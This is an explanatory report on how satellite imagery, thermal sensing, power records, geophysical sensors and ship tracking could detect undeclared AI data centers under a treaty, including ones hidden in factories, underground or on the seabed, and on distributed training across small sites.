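Chips missing from a count still have to run somewhere, and thousands of them together give off a lot of heat. A rack of ordinary servers, a cabinet about as tall as a door, commonly uses about 10 kilowatts. A standard rack of Nvidia AI chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Large AI sites therefore usually need cooling equipment so bulky that it sits on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can see it.

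Researchers have tested this kind of search only on data centers that nobody was trying to hide, so their results come from easy conditions.

### How Epoch AI maps a site

The largest public search is Epoch AI's map of AI data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers start with leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and older databases rather than with images. If a lead gives only a town or county, they look through satellite images of the area or use AI tools to find a permit with an exact address. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land, found large buildings nearby and matched them to an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

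A search for one data center sometimes turns up others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, the researchers came across data centers belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

A data center can look much like a warehouse or factory from above, so the researchers look for a combination of features:

- cooling units, which are usually boxes with fans on top;
- backup generators, which stand in rows beside the building;
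- a substation, which in the United States is normally an open grey yard but in China is often inside a building.

Permits add detail that images lack. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so an American operator normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number and power of the planned generators. Their combined power often matches the site's peak demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than that. In other countries, researchers may find no permits online.

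Epoch AI then estimates the site's power from its cooling units. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, it worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. The rest is simple arithmetic:

- IT power = capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total power = IT power × 1.2 to 1.4

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. The factor in the second line adds the electricity for cooling and other services. Epoch AI normally sets it at 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

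At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, close to the figure of about 212 megawatts calculated from the towers' water flow listed in a permit.

Few estimates will be that close. According to the product specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI's estimates have fallen between 77% and 118% of the reference figures it could find, but this is a weak test because it had adjusted the model to fit those same figures. Epoch AI also calculates that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for an estimate of 100 megawatts is a range of about 71 to 140.

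Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI's model does not work on Amazon's standard data centers because they have no obvious fans outside, though one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

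For the best-documented sites, the researchers can compare several sources. Six sources for Stargate Abilene in Texas gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147.

### From power to computing

An inspector who knows a site's power still has to work out how much computing it supports, which depends on the chips. Epoch AI usually infers these from who owns the site and which chips that company was buying shortly before the site opened. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site on the map, has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s on 1,246 megawatts of IT power, or about 1,180 per megawatt, according to Epoch AI. A Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 on 170 megawatts, or about 480 per megawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. An analyst who measured the Huawei site's power perfectly but assumed it used the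 same chips as Colossus 2 would overestimate its computing by a factor of about 2.5.

Images also don't establish who is using the chips. A second site in Inner Mongolia is larger, at 221 megawatts, but Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* says only that the site's chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

### The share mapped and the share hidden

Epoch AI launched the map in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. According to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), these sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered by then, a share it gives as about 15%.

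Some press reports reversed the meaning of this figure. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* correctly reported that the map covered 15% of the world's AI computing. TechSpot then wrote that roughly 15% was in a "hidden subset" of sites too obscure for anyone to have mentioned. In fact, about 85% was missing from the map, and Epoch AI did not claim that anyone was hiding it. Koopmanschap and Barten make a smaller error by applying the 15% to a later world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The original 2.5 million is only about 12% of that total.

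Coverage has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports covering 44% of global AI computing across 86 sites in September 2026. On 3 December, Epoch AI estimated the share at 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The map now has 99 sites, with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts.

Epoch AI's choice of sites probably explains most of the remaining 54%. The group concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also warns that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing.

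The coverage figure is a poor guide to how well a search would work under a treaty, because it depends on where Epoch AI has looked so far and how much the owners have disclosed. A government with its own satellites and intelligence could search harder, but it would be looking for sites that their owners had not announced.

### Checking a site that is already known

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) examined what images can add at two known sites. Its author had also worked on Epoch AI's map, so the two projects are not fully independent.

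Satellite images from May 2024 showed construction yards at the site of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, five months before the builder, Khazna, announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame still looked incomplete in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also postponed the opening. It first promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 for the initial phase.

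The other site was Colossus, the older neighbour of Colossus 2. The local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 megawatts for one substation there. A satellite image showed a second substation of about the same size, so the study inferred that it had the same capacity, which the utility's announcements broadly confirmed. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, at 200 to 500 megawatts for a site with a published capacity of 300 megawatts.

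Colossus is also a small example of enforcement. The local authorities had allowed its owner, xAI, to install 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Counting turbines was enough to check whether the declaration was correct because the site's location and the terms of the permit were already known.

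The study gives much less reason to expect a complete count. It concludes that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers without a lead, because the buildings may be too generic to recognise. Epoch AI's success in Madison County is consistent with this, since the researchers had to search about 1,900 square kilometres and China is about 5,000 times as large.

Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost about $144 million. A government could afford that, and could also skip deserts and mountains or use its own satellites. Examining the images is harder than getting them. According to the study, automatic detection of data centers is still mostly conceptual, partly because they are hard to tell apart from other industrial buildings.

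### An image classifier with four misses

In 2025, Joshua Clymer built the Data Center Classifier, a small automatic detector that sorts satellite images of buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on it for their claim that satellites can reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

The classifier reportedly recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample. It missed all four facilities below 10 megawatts, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts and included a small university cluster. Because the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, detection could start to fail anywhere in that range, and the threshold could vary from building to building.

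Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger facilities were in the sample, and a perfect score is weaker evidence if there were few. A classifier that misses a quarter of large data centers would have about a 6% chance of finding all of them if there were ten, and less than a one-in-a-million chance if there were 50.

They also do not report false positives, the ordinary buildings that the classifier wrongly labelled as data centers. A program that labelled every building a data center would correctly identify 100% of the real ones. Without the false-positive rate, nobody can judge how useful the classifier would be for searching a whole country.

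Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis and assumes nobody is hiding the facility. They see it as evidence that detection is possible at that size. It does not establish the smallest size a search could find, since more effort might reveal smaller facilities, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in published research.

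### How facilities blend in as they shrink

Koopmanschap and Barten also explain why smaller data centers should be harder to find. They compare the equipment a data center of each size needs with the equipment in ordinary American commercial buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Ordinary buildings that have it | Similar power users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | The same types as for 10,000, with about ten times the capacity | No separate figure | The largest cryptocurrency mines and heavy industry |
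| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of others | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, plus mines, factories and large campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers, plus hospitals, hotels and cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, plus millions of American businesses |

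The data center counts come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who thought their figure for sites above 10 megawatts was probably too low. The counts for the two smallest sizes include all larger data centers.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a 10,000-chip facility could be detected from its cooling towers. It fits into about 2,000 square metres, roughly the size of a supermarket, but needs cooling towers of a kind that is economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Few buildings that small have any cooling tower, so a row of tall ones would look odd.

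At 1,000 chips, a data center's cooling equipment no longer looks out of place. Its air-cooled chillers are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad, and a hospital or hotel may have the same ones. The condensers of a 100-chip facility look like those of a shop or small office.

Koopmanschap and Barten call central chillers unremarkable, although only 3% of commercial buildings have them. Yet they treat cooling towers, which are found on 3% of smaller buildings, as a useful clue. The percentages alone do not explain this difference, so the clue must be the size of the towers relative to the building, and an analyst would have to measure both.

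The 10,000-chip figure will also shift as chips become more efficient. Ten megawatts of IT power supports about 11,800 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, and about 4,800 at the Huawei site's. Parties to a treaty limiting computing would need to update their estimate of how much computing a site just too small to detect could do.

### Infrared images

Infrared imaging, which records heat, could be a more direct test than counting cooling fans. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) call it particularly promising for finding concealed data centers because the heat from these facilities is difficult to mask.

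The density of the heat that data centers give off supports the case for finding them with infrared cameras. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, a 10-megawatt, 2,000-square-metre data center gives off about 5,000 watts per square metre. That is about 30 times as much per square metre as a centrifuge plant, which infrared cameras cannot pick out, and half as much as a gaseous diffusion plant.

Infrared images from satellites are less sharp than ordinary photographs. An example in the Federation of American Scientists study is HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, which can distinguish details of about 3.5 metres. At that resolution, a building of 2,000 square metres covers about 160 pixels. An analyst could tell that the building was warm, but could not count the small fans on an air-cooled chiller. The study leaves testing such images on data centers to future research.

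A cooling tower that evaporates water carries much of its heat away in vapour, so it can look cooler in thermal images than an air-cooled unit with the same load. Many factories and power stations are also hot, so a warm building is only a possible data center until someone checks what it does.

So far, heat has been more useful for checking whether a known site is running than for finding unknown ones. SynMax, a company that sells satellite monitoring, flew a drone with an infrared camera over a new 50-megawatt data center unit at Vineland with a reported start date of October 2025. The cooling equipment on the roof was uniformly cold, and SynMax concluded that the unit was not yet operating. Its satellite monitoring had also not yet classed the unit as complete. Inspectors could use the same method to confirm that a site is idle after a country has agreed to shut it down. But drones need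 access to the airspace, which a country with something to hide could refuse.

Ordinary satellite photographs can also show signs that a data center is operating. At the Huawei site, Epoch AI looked for coloured smears on the cooling fans, which spinning fans can leave because many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment. In March 2026, vapour was visible above one building's towers. A second building had towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it. By May, the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside, and Epoch AI counted it as operational.

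### Electricity records

A data center draws a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An analyst with access to utility meter readings can therefore look for loads that are large and nearly constant.

Other users have the same pattern, including smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and cold stores. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. They average 75 megawatts each, enough for a data center of 75,000 H100-equivalents on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate. These sites are also buildings full of computer chips, so they would be hard to tell from AI data centers by their power use or heat.

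A meter reading can also make a data center seem smaller than it is. Epoch AI estimates that data centers use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. An average reading of 10 megawatts could therefore come from a site with a capacity of 12.5 to about 17 megawatts.

Access to the records may be the bigger obstacle. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that a utility has to cooperate. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could also get grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices, but they caution that such rough measurements may detect only large violations. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to see whether the growth figures were exaggerated. That comparison works for a whole economy, where even a 100-megawatt data center would account for a tiny share of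 electricity use.

Some data centers also make their own electricity, which would not appear in grid records. Colossus and Stargate Abilene both have gas turbines, though neither site was meant to be secret. Turbines are large enough to count in satellite images, so the images can fill part of this gap.

### A thousand false alarms

Hidden data centers would be rare, so even an accurate search would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program scans images of a million buildings, ten of which contain undeclared data centers. It recognises all ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other buildings. That produces about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of the flagged buildings contain undeclared data centers. Inspectors who made 20 visits a year would need about 50 years to check every flagged building.

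A rate of 0.1% would already be very good. A simpler program that flagged every small building with a cooling tower would flag about 3% of small buildings, or 30,000 in a million.

Electricity records could shorten the list. If they cleared 95% of the 1,000 false alarms and wrongly cleared one of the ten real sites, 50 false alarms and nine data centers would remain. This estimate treats errors in images and power records as independent, as Koopmanschap and Barten do, but a factory with large cooling towers usually uses a lot of electricity too. If half of the 1,000 false alarms were heavy power users of this kind, the records would clear none of those 500.

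| Search | False alarms | Real sites on the list | Share of the list that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images alone | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Images and power records, unrelated mistakes | 50 | 9 | 15% |
| Images and power records, half the false alarms are heavy power users | 525 | 9 | 1.7% |

Inspectors can therefore use images only to rank sites for further checks. They would first remove declared data centers and known factories. They could then put the buildings with the most cooling for their size at the top of the list and look for permits, chip deliveries or informants connected with them.

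Looking only at new construction would make the list much shorter. If 2% of the million buildings were new each year (another invented figure), the same program would produce about 20 false alarms a year instead of 1,000. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show land clearing and new buildings but are too coarse for counting fans. At the Huawei site, the first building opened about 20 months after clearing began, so a yearly comparison would have caught the work at least once before any chips were running. A yearly comparison would miss a data center installed in an existing building.

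## Data centers disguised as factories, underground or under the sea

A government that wanted to hide a large data center could put it inside an ordinary industrial site, build it underground or sink it in the sea. Nobody has published a search exercise for any of these hiding places. The evidence comes from engineering estimates, many reliable only to the nearest power of ten, and from older research on military bunkers.

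| | Visible during construction | During operation | During maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial building | New power and cooling equipment | Heat and power use that the products do not explain | Very little |
| Underground hall | Excavated rock, tunnel entrances, vibration | Vents, water pipes, power lines, guards | Traffic at the entrances |
| Seabed cluster | Shipyard work, cable-laying ships, crane barges | Slight warming and a hum near the site | Ships returning to the same place |

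### A factory with no products

A data center disguised as an industrial building attracts little notice during construction. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, point out that equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments and that nobody is surprised to see staff come and go. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, put more weight on the drawbacks, since a disguised or underground site would probably cost more than an open one and need more accomplices, any of whom might talk. The two views are compatible because Baker and colleagues compare a disguised site with an ordinary data center, while Teague and colleagues compare it with one on the seabed.

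Scher and Thiergart think power use would not reveal a site with 5,000 H100s, which needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They also expect that a state could hide the differences between an AI data center's cooling equipment and an ordinary data center's. For larger sites, they note that the US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts, so some governments have plenty of experience generating power off the public grid. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal but don't rule out hiding one, and they acknowledge that nobody has studied deliberate concealment in much depth.

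A better clue may be that a data center ships no goods. Suppose a building drawing 100 megawatts claims to be a metal works that uses 10 megawatt-hours per tonne (both numbers are invented). It should produce about 88,000 tonnes a year, or about ten 25-tonne lorryloads a day, and take in raw material as well. A few months of satellite images of the loading yard could show whether traffic on that scale exists. For a 6-megawatt building, the same calculation gives four lorries a week, which an analyst could easily miss. The comparison also becomes much harder if a real factory shares the site, as the civilian plant at Stepnogorsk did with the Soviet weapons plant behind it.

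Inspectors with access to a building could check it more directly. Baker and colleagues suggest adopting the IAEA's practice of comparing a plant's design with the building during construction to check for hidden rooms. This helps only with buildings that the state has declared. Supplier records could help with undeclared ones, because a data center needs many specialised components besides chips. However, Baker and colleagues class supplier records, satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplements to other methods, since each has a narrow scope or a determined state could get around it.

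### Digging and cooling an underground hall

Building a data center underground hides the computers, but satellites can photograph the heap of excavated rock. A hall for 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 2,000 square metres of floor. If it is 6 metres high, the builders must remove 12,000 cubic metres of rock, or at least 1,200 lorryloads of 10 cubic metres each. Access tunnels and cooling plant require more digging. A posting for a research project from ORISE, a US Department of Energy institute, proposes automatic detection of underground construction because surface signatures are most common at that stage.

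A heap of excavated rock is evidence of digging but doesn't reveal its purpose, since mines and civil engineering works produce the same heaps. American intelligence faced this problem at Kumchang-ri in North Korea, where a suspected nuclear plant turned out to be a set of empty tunnels. A data center in an old mine may also need little new excavation.

A concealed data center must also get rid of its heat. A 10-megawatt hall cooled by air that warms by 15 °C would need about 550 cubic metres of air per second. Even at 10 metres per second, the speed of a strong breeze, that requires an opening of about 55 square metres. Water carries heat far better, so about 240 litres per second would be enough if it warmed by 10 °C, but the site would then need a river, a lake or cooling towers. Analysts can look for large vents, water intakes and new power lines at sites with no obvious need for them.

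*Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Happer, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999) is the most detailed public study of the problem. They wrote it for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as part of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government. They reported that countries had built hundreds of underground installations, many after the Gulf War showed how easily precision weapons could destroy buildings on the surface. Satellite images could help to find such a site and track the people and vehicles above it, but did not readily reveal what it was for.

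### What sensors in the ground can pick up

Geophysical sensing measures disturbances in the ground, sea or air, such as vibrations, magnetic fields and tiny changes in gravity. The *MASINT Primer* (2022), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists the construction of underground facilities among the activities this sensing can reveal. Koopmanschap and Barten write that sensors might also pick up the compressors and fans that cool a finished data center.

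The main limitation is distance. Happer and colleagues gave these ranges for the methods they reviewed:

| Method | What it could reveal | Range | Outlook in 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geophones (ground vibration sensors) | Where machines are | Up to 1 km | Promising |
| Sensors near power lines | Current and voltage used by machinery | About 100 m | Promising |
| Stray electromagnetic emissions | Where machines are | About 1 km | Uncertain |
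| Seismic imaging | Size and shape | About 100 m | Uncertain |
| Gravity measurements | Size and shape | About 100 m | Uncertain |

To locate a machine, analysts need recordings from at least three geophones placed all around it, and preferably more. The higher frequencies, between about 100 and 250 vibrations a second, give the most precise location but fade fastest. To record the highest of them reliably, a geophone must be within about 20 to 60 metres of the machine in soil, or 200 to 600 metres in solid rock.

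Digging is much easier to detect from its vibrations than computing. A tunnel-boring machine presses directly against the rock and runs at megawatt power levels, and geophones about 50 metres above one have recorded its vibrations. Vibration amplitude grows with the square root of the acoustic power entering the rock, so if a boring machine put in 10,000 times as much as a cooling plant (a hypothetical ratio), its vibrations would be 100 times as strong at the same distance. Putting the plant's cooling fans on vibration-damping mounts would make them even harder to detect.

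Lasers can measure the vibrations of a surface, such as a vent or a transformer, from a distance by reflecting off it. But on bare ground, the measurements of 1990s laser systems were far noisier than those of geophones, and Happer and colleagues thought the lasers impractical beyond a fraction of a kilometre.

Koopmanschap and Barten call geophysical sensing "a confirmation tool, not a search tool". ODNI's primer, which they cite, does not make that distinction, but the ranges in the JASON study support it. A geophone that detects everything within a kilometre covers about 3 square kilometres, so covering China would take about 3 million of them. A few dozen might be enough to check one suspicious hillside, if someone could place them there.

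Electronics have improved greatly since 1999, but the problem is still hard. A project at the NNSS, the former American nuclear test site in Nevada, reports "incremental progress" from combining several kinds of remote measurement. Happer and colleagues noted that almost every earlier report on underground facilities had said there were "no silver bullets", and that most had recommended combining technical methods with human sources.

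### The bunkers near Beijing

A site near Beijing shows that an underground project can be visible while its purpose remains uncertain. The Express Tribune's *China building world's largest military command centre to protect leaders* (2025) describes a 1,500-acre (about 600-hectare) construction site some 20 miles south-west of the city. According to Taiwan News, American intelligence officials believe holes visible in satellite photographs will hold bunkers for China's leaders. Renny Babiarz, a former American government satellite-imagery analyst, saw signs of several underground facilities linked by passages but said a full assessment would need more data.

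In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggests that the complex could have another use, sheltering a data center for developing artificial general intelligence. He argues that the site has plenty of room, that its military purpose already explains the guards and the digging, and that a nearby lake could supply cooling water and partly mask the heat. He also thinks that training a model at one large site would be more efficient than training it across several distant ones.

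These arguments show only that the complex might suit a data center. Webster reports no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, based on what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review. He adds that a government committed to a secret program would try to hide the evidence. That is true, but the CIA reasoned in much the same way about Iraq's mobile weapons plants, which did not exist. His suggestion is best treated as a hypothesis that analysts could test, for example by looking for a new substation or cooling plant much larger than a command center needs.

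An inspection would be a more decisive test, but China would have to let foreigners into what may become its wartime headquarters. Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments keep AI data centers out of sensitive military sites, because verification there could be much harder.

### Computers on the seabed

Underwater data centers already exist, although they are small. Engineers seal servers in a steel capsule, lower it to the seabed from a barge and connect it to the shore by a cable that carries electricity and data. Seawater cools the servers, so the site needs no chillers or cooling towers. One design fills the capsule with dry nitrogen at normal air pressure. Another, proposed by the American company Subsea Cloud, surrounds the servers with an electrically insulating liquid that balances the pressure of the sea.

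| Project | In the water | Depth | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Natick, first phase | California, 2015 | 11 m | About 24 servers |
| Microsoft's Natick, second phase | Orkney, 2018 to 2020 | 36 m | 864 servers, 240 kW |
| Highlander, Hainan | China, first commercial module in 2023 | 35 m | Two modules of about 400 servers |
| Highlander, Shanghai | China, operating since May 2026 | Not fully submerged | 2.3 MW, with 24 MW planned |

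Teague and colleagues compiled these figures from company statements and press reports, many of which nobody has independently checked. The Chinese company Highlander is the only one running commercial underwater data centers. Subsea Cloud, an American company, has announced projects, but Teague and colleagues could not verify that any of its capsules was operating. NetworkOcean, also American, planned a half-megawatt test in San Francisco Bay, but two California agencies said it lacked the necessary permits.

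Fewer than 1% of the servers in Natick's second capsule failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft attributed this to the nitrogen inside and the absence of people bumping into things. But nobody could repair the servers that did fail, so software moved their work to other servers. Microsoft ended the project in 2024.

### Why 100,000 chips would be hard to maintain

Teague and colleagues examine whether a state could hide a major training run underwater, using a seabed cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents as their example. The chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts, and the rest of the servers and the network would bring the total to about 150 megawatts, or up to 200 with denser hardware. At 2 megawatts per capsule, the cluster would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. No independently verified underwater capsule has been that powerful. With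 capsules of Natick's size, the state would need between 625 and about 830.

Power and cooling look manageable. Undersea cables already carry more than a gigawatt, and cooling took only 3% of the power at Natick's first site. Networking is harder, since the chips in a training run constantly exchange data. One reference design for 8,192 chips uses 292 large switches. Copper cables between racks reach only about 3 metres and the usual short-range optical links about 50 metres, so engineers would have to pack the equipment tightly. Teague and colleagues think a state could solve this if it accepted the expense.

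Maintenance is the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every 30 minutes. Technicians do common repairs by hand, such as unplugging and reconnecting an optical transceiver or cleaning dust off a fibre. Nitrogen makes chips fail less often but does not prevent these optical faults.

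Physical repairs would be less frequent than the interruptions in Meta's figure, because software can restart some interrupted runs on spare machines. But each repair would be very disruptive, because a crew would have to raise a whole capsule to replace one part, and a 2-megawatt capsule would hold about 1,000 to 1,300 H100-equivalents. Subsea Cloud claims it can retrieve a capsule in 4 to 16 hours, but nobody has demonstrated this at scale.

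A state could instead install many spare chips and network links and route work around the failures. Teague and colleagues expect that this would still cause severe delays. They conclude that such a cluster is technically feasible, but only for a wealthy state that cares more about secrecy than about cost or speed.

### How much the sea would warm

All of the cluster's electricity would end up as heat in the water. Teague and colleagues calculate how fast the water would have to move to keep the warming at the surface to 0.3 °C, which is within the natural variation of even the steadier ocean basins:

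- Current speed = heat ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × warming × width × depth of mixing)
- 200 MW ÷ (4.0 million J per m³ per °C × 0.3 °C × 100 m × 10 m) ≈ 0.17 m/s

A cubic metre of seawater absorbs 1.2 million joules as it warms by 0.3 °C. To carry away 200 megawatts and limit the warming to 0.3 °C, about 167 cubic metres of seawater must flow past the cluster every second. A stream 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep supplies that much at 0.17 metres per second. At 1 metre per second, the same stream would warm by only 0.05 °C.

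Open coastal currents usually flow much faster than 0.17 metres per second, so Teague and colleagues think satellites would probably miss the heat. To favour detection, they assumed the highest power, a narrow cluster and shallow mixing. However, they compare the warming with natural variation at a single moment. A cluster would warm the same place all year, so analysts who averaged many images might detect a smaller difference.

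Satellite measurements of sea temperature are also coarse. Each pixel of a thermal image from the American satellite Landsat-8 covers about a hectare, so the whole cluster would fill between two and nine pixels. Researchers have used satellites to track warm water up to 100 kilometres from a South Korean nuclear power station, but that plant generates about 5,900 megawatts and releases the water at one point on the surface. The newer HotSat-2 takes much sharper images but lacks the infrared channels needed to measure absolute sea temperature.

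A data center would be much harder to hide in calm water. In nearly still fresh water, 150 megawatts would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C if the heat mixed to a depth of 35 metres, and by 2.4 °C if summer layering kept it in the top 10 metres. The heat of a very large data center would therefore probably be detectable in the lake near Beijing, which makes Webster's suggestion that the lake could mask it doubtful.

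### How far the hum would carry

The most recognisable sound would be the hum of the transformers that lower the voltage, at 100 or 120 vibrations a second. From published noise ratings for transformers on land, Teague and colleagues estimate that the whole cluster would produce 127 to 147 decibels on the scale used for underwater sound, measured at 1 metre. They assume that a hydrophone, an underwater microphone, could detect the hum at 75 decibels. The sound can therefore lose between 52 and 72 decibels on the way. They estimate the loss as follows:

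- Loss in decibels = 15 × log₁₀(distance in metres)

This gives a range of 3 to 60 kilometres. The paper uses a working range of about 5 to 20 kilometres because shallow water absorbs more sound over long distances than the formula allows for.

This range is very uncertain. Teague and colleagues estimate the cluster's loudness to within 15 decibels either way, and by their formula an error of 15 decibels changes the range tenfold. They also took the background noise from a deep-water site, and coastal waters are generally noisier. To detect the cluster from 5 to 20 kilometres away, listeners would probably have to put their sensors inside the other state's territorial waters, which extend about 22 kilometres from the coast. A single line along 1,000 kilometres of coastline would need 25 to 100 sensors. The floating type that navies drop from aircraft works for up to eight hours, so it would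 need replacing three times a day.

The US Navy's network for tracking submarines would not fill the gap, because it relies on a deep layer of the ocean that carries sound over hundreds of kilometres. Hearing a hum is also not enough to identify its source, because ships' generators, offshore platforms, pumping stations and wind farms hum at similar frequencies. A single offshore wind turbine, at about 156 decibels, is louder than the whole cluster is estimated to be.

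To confirm a suspicion, inspectors could send a small underwater drone to map the seabed with sonar and produce an image of the capsules. An alert host could hear the drone coming, so Teague and colleagues think that an agreement would have to permit such surveys explicitly and that a state that refused them would attract suspicion.

### Watching the shipyards and the cable ships

A seabed cluster would be easiest to detect before it started running. Its capsules would have hulls similar to those of submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can design and build. Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 shipyards worldwide could make the capsules, and satellites can photograph all of these yards. If demand grew, ordinary factories might start producing capsules in series, which would make monitoring shipyards less useful.

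Laying the cable is an even narrower bottleneck. About 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables that a large cluster needs. These ships carry transponders that broadcast their identity and position. If a crew switches its transponder off, radar satellites can still detect the ship through cloud and at night, and analysts can look for ships that appear on radar but aren't broadcasting. Governments and researchers already use this method to detect illegal fishing and sanctions evasion.

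Ship tracking would miss a cable laid before monitoring began, and analysts could not easily use it to distinguish a data center's cable from an ordinary commercial one. Highlander's Shanghai site gets more than 95% of its power from an offshore wind farm, so a cable ship at a wind farm may be there for the farm itself or for a data center. Frequent repairs would give analysts more chances to detect a site, because ships would have to keep returning to the same patch of sea.

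Teague and colleagues conclude that a state is much more likely to hide a data center on land, either underground or in an ordinary industrial building, than under the sea. Technicians could walk in to repair it, and the builders would not need a rare ship. They concede that a site on land may be easier to detect once it is running, but think the difficulty of hiding construction at sea outweighs this. They did not calculate the signatures of land sites in as much detail as those of undersea sites, so the comparison is partly a matter of judgement. But it depends more on repairs and ships than on the uncertain estimates of heat and noise. Those practical difficulties would remain even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of ten.

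## Computing power spread over many small or movable sites

A state might also split a large project among many small buildings on land, so that none of them stands out. This used to be impractical because AI training needed all its chips close together. In a standard training run, the chips process a batch of data, work out small corrections to the model and share them before starting the next batch. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

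Distributed training spreads the work over several linked sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centers from communities that pool chips over the internet. The companies can keep the standard training method and pay for faster links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt project spread over 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre that would add less than 1% to the construction cost. Splitting the project would make it easier to power, but each site would still draw at least 300 megawatts, so it would be no easier to hide. Small sites on ordinary connections need a training method that sends much less data.

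### Training apart and exchanging updates

In 2023 Google researchers published such a method, called DiLoCo. It repeats four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data, for up to 500 batches, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how much its copy has changed and sends that change out.
4. The sites average the changes, apply the average to the starting model and begin again from the result.

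In its simplest form, the last step is:

- New shared model = old shared model + step size × average change

The traffic between sites depends on the size of the model and the time between exchanges. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, and the sites exchange updates once an hour. Each update is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. If a central server averages the updates and returns one copy of the result, each site needs about 4.4 gigabits per second in each direction, averaged over the hour. Exchanging the same updates every five seconds would require 3.2 terabits per second.

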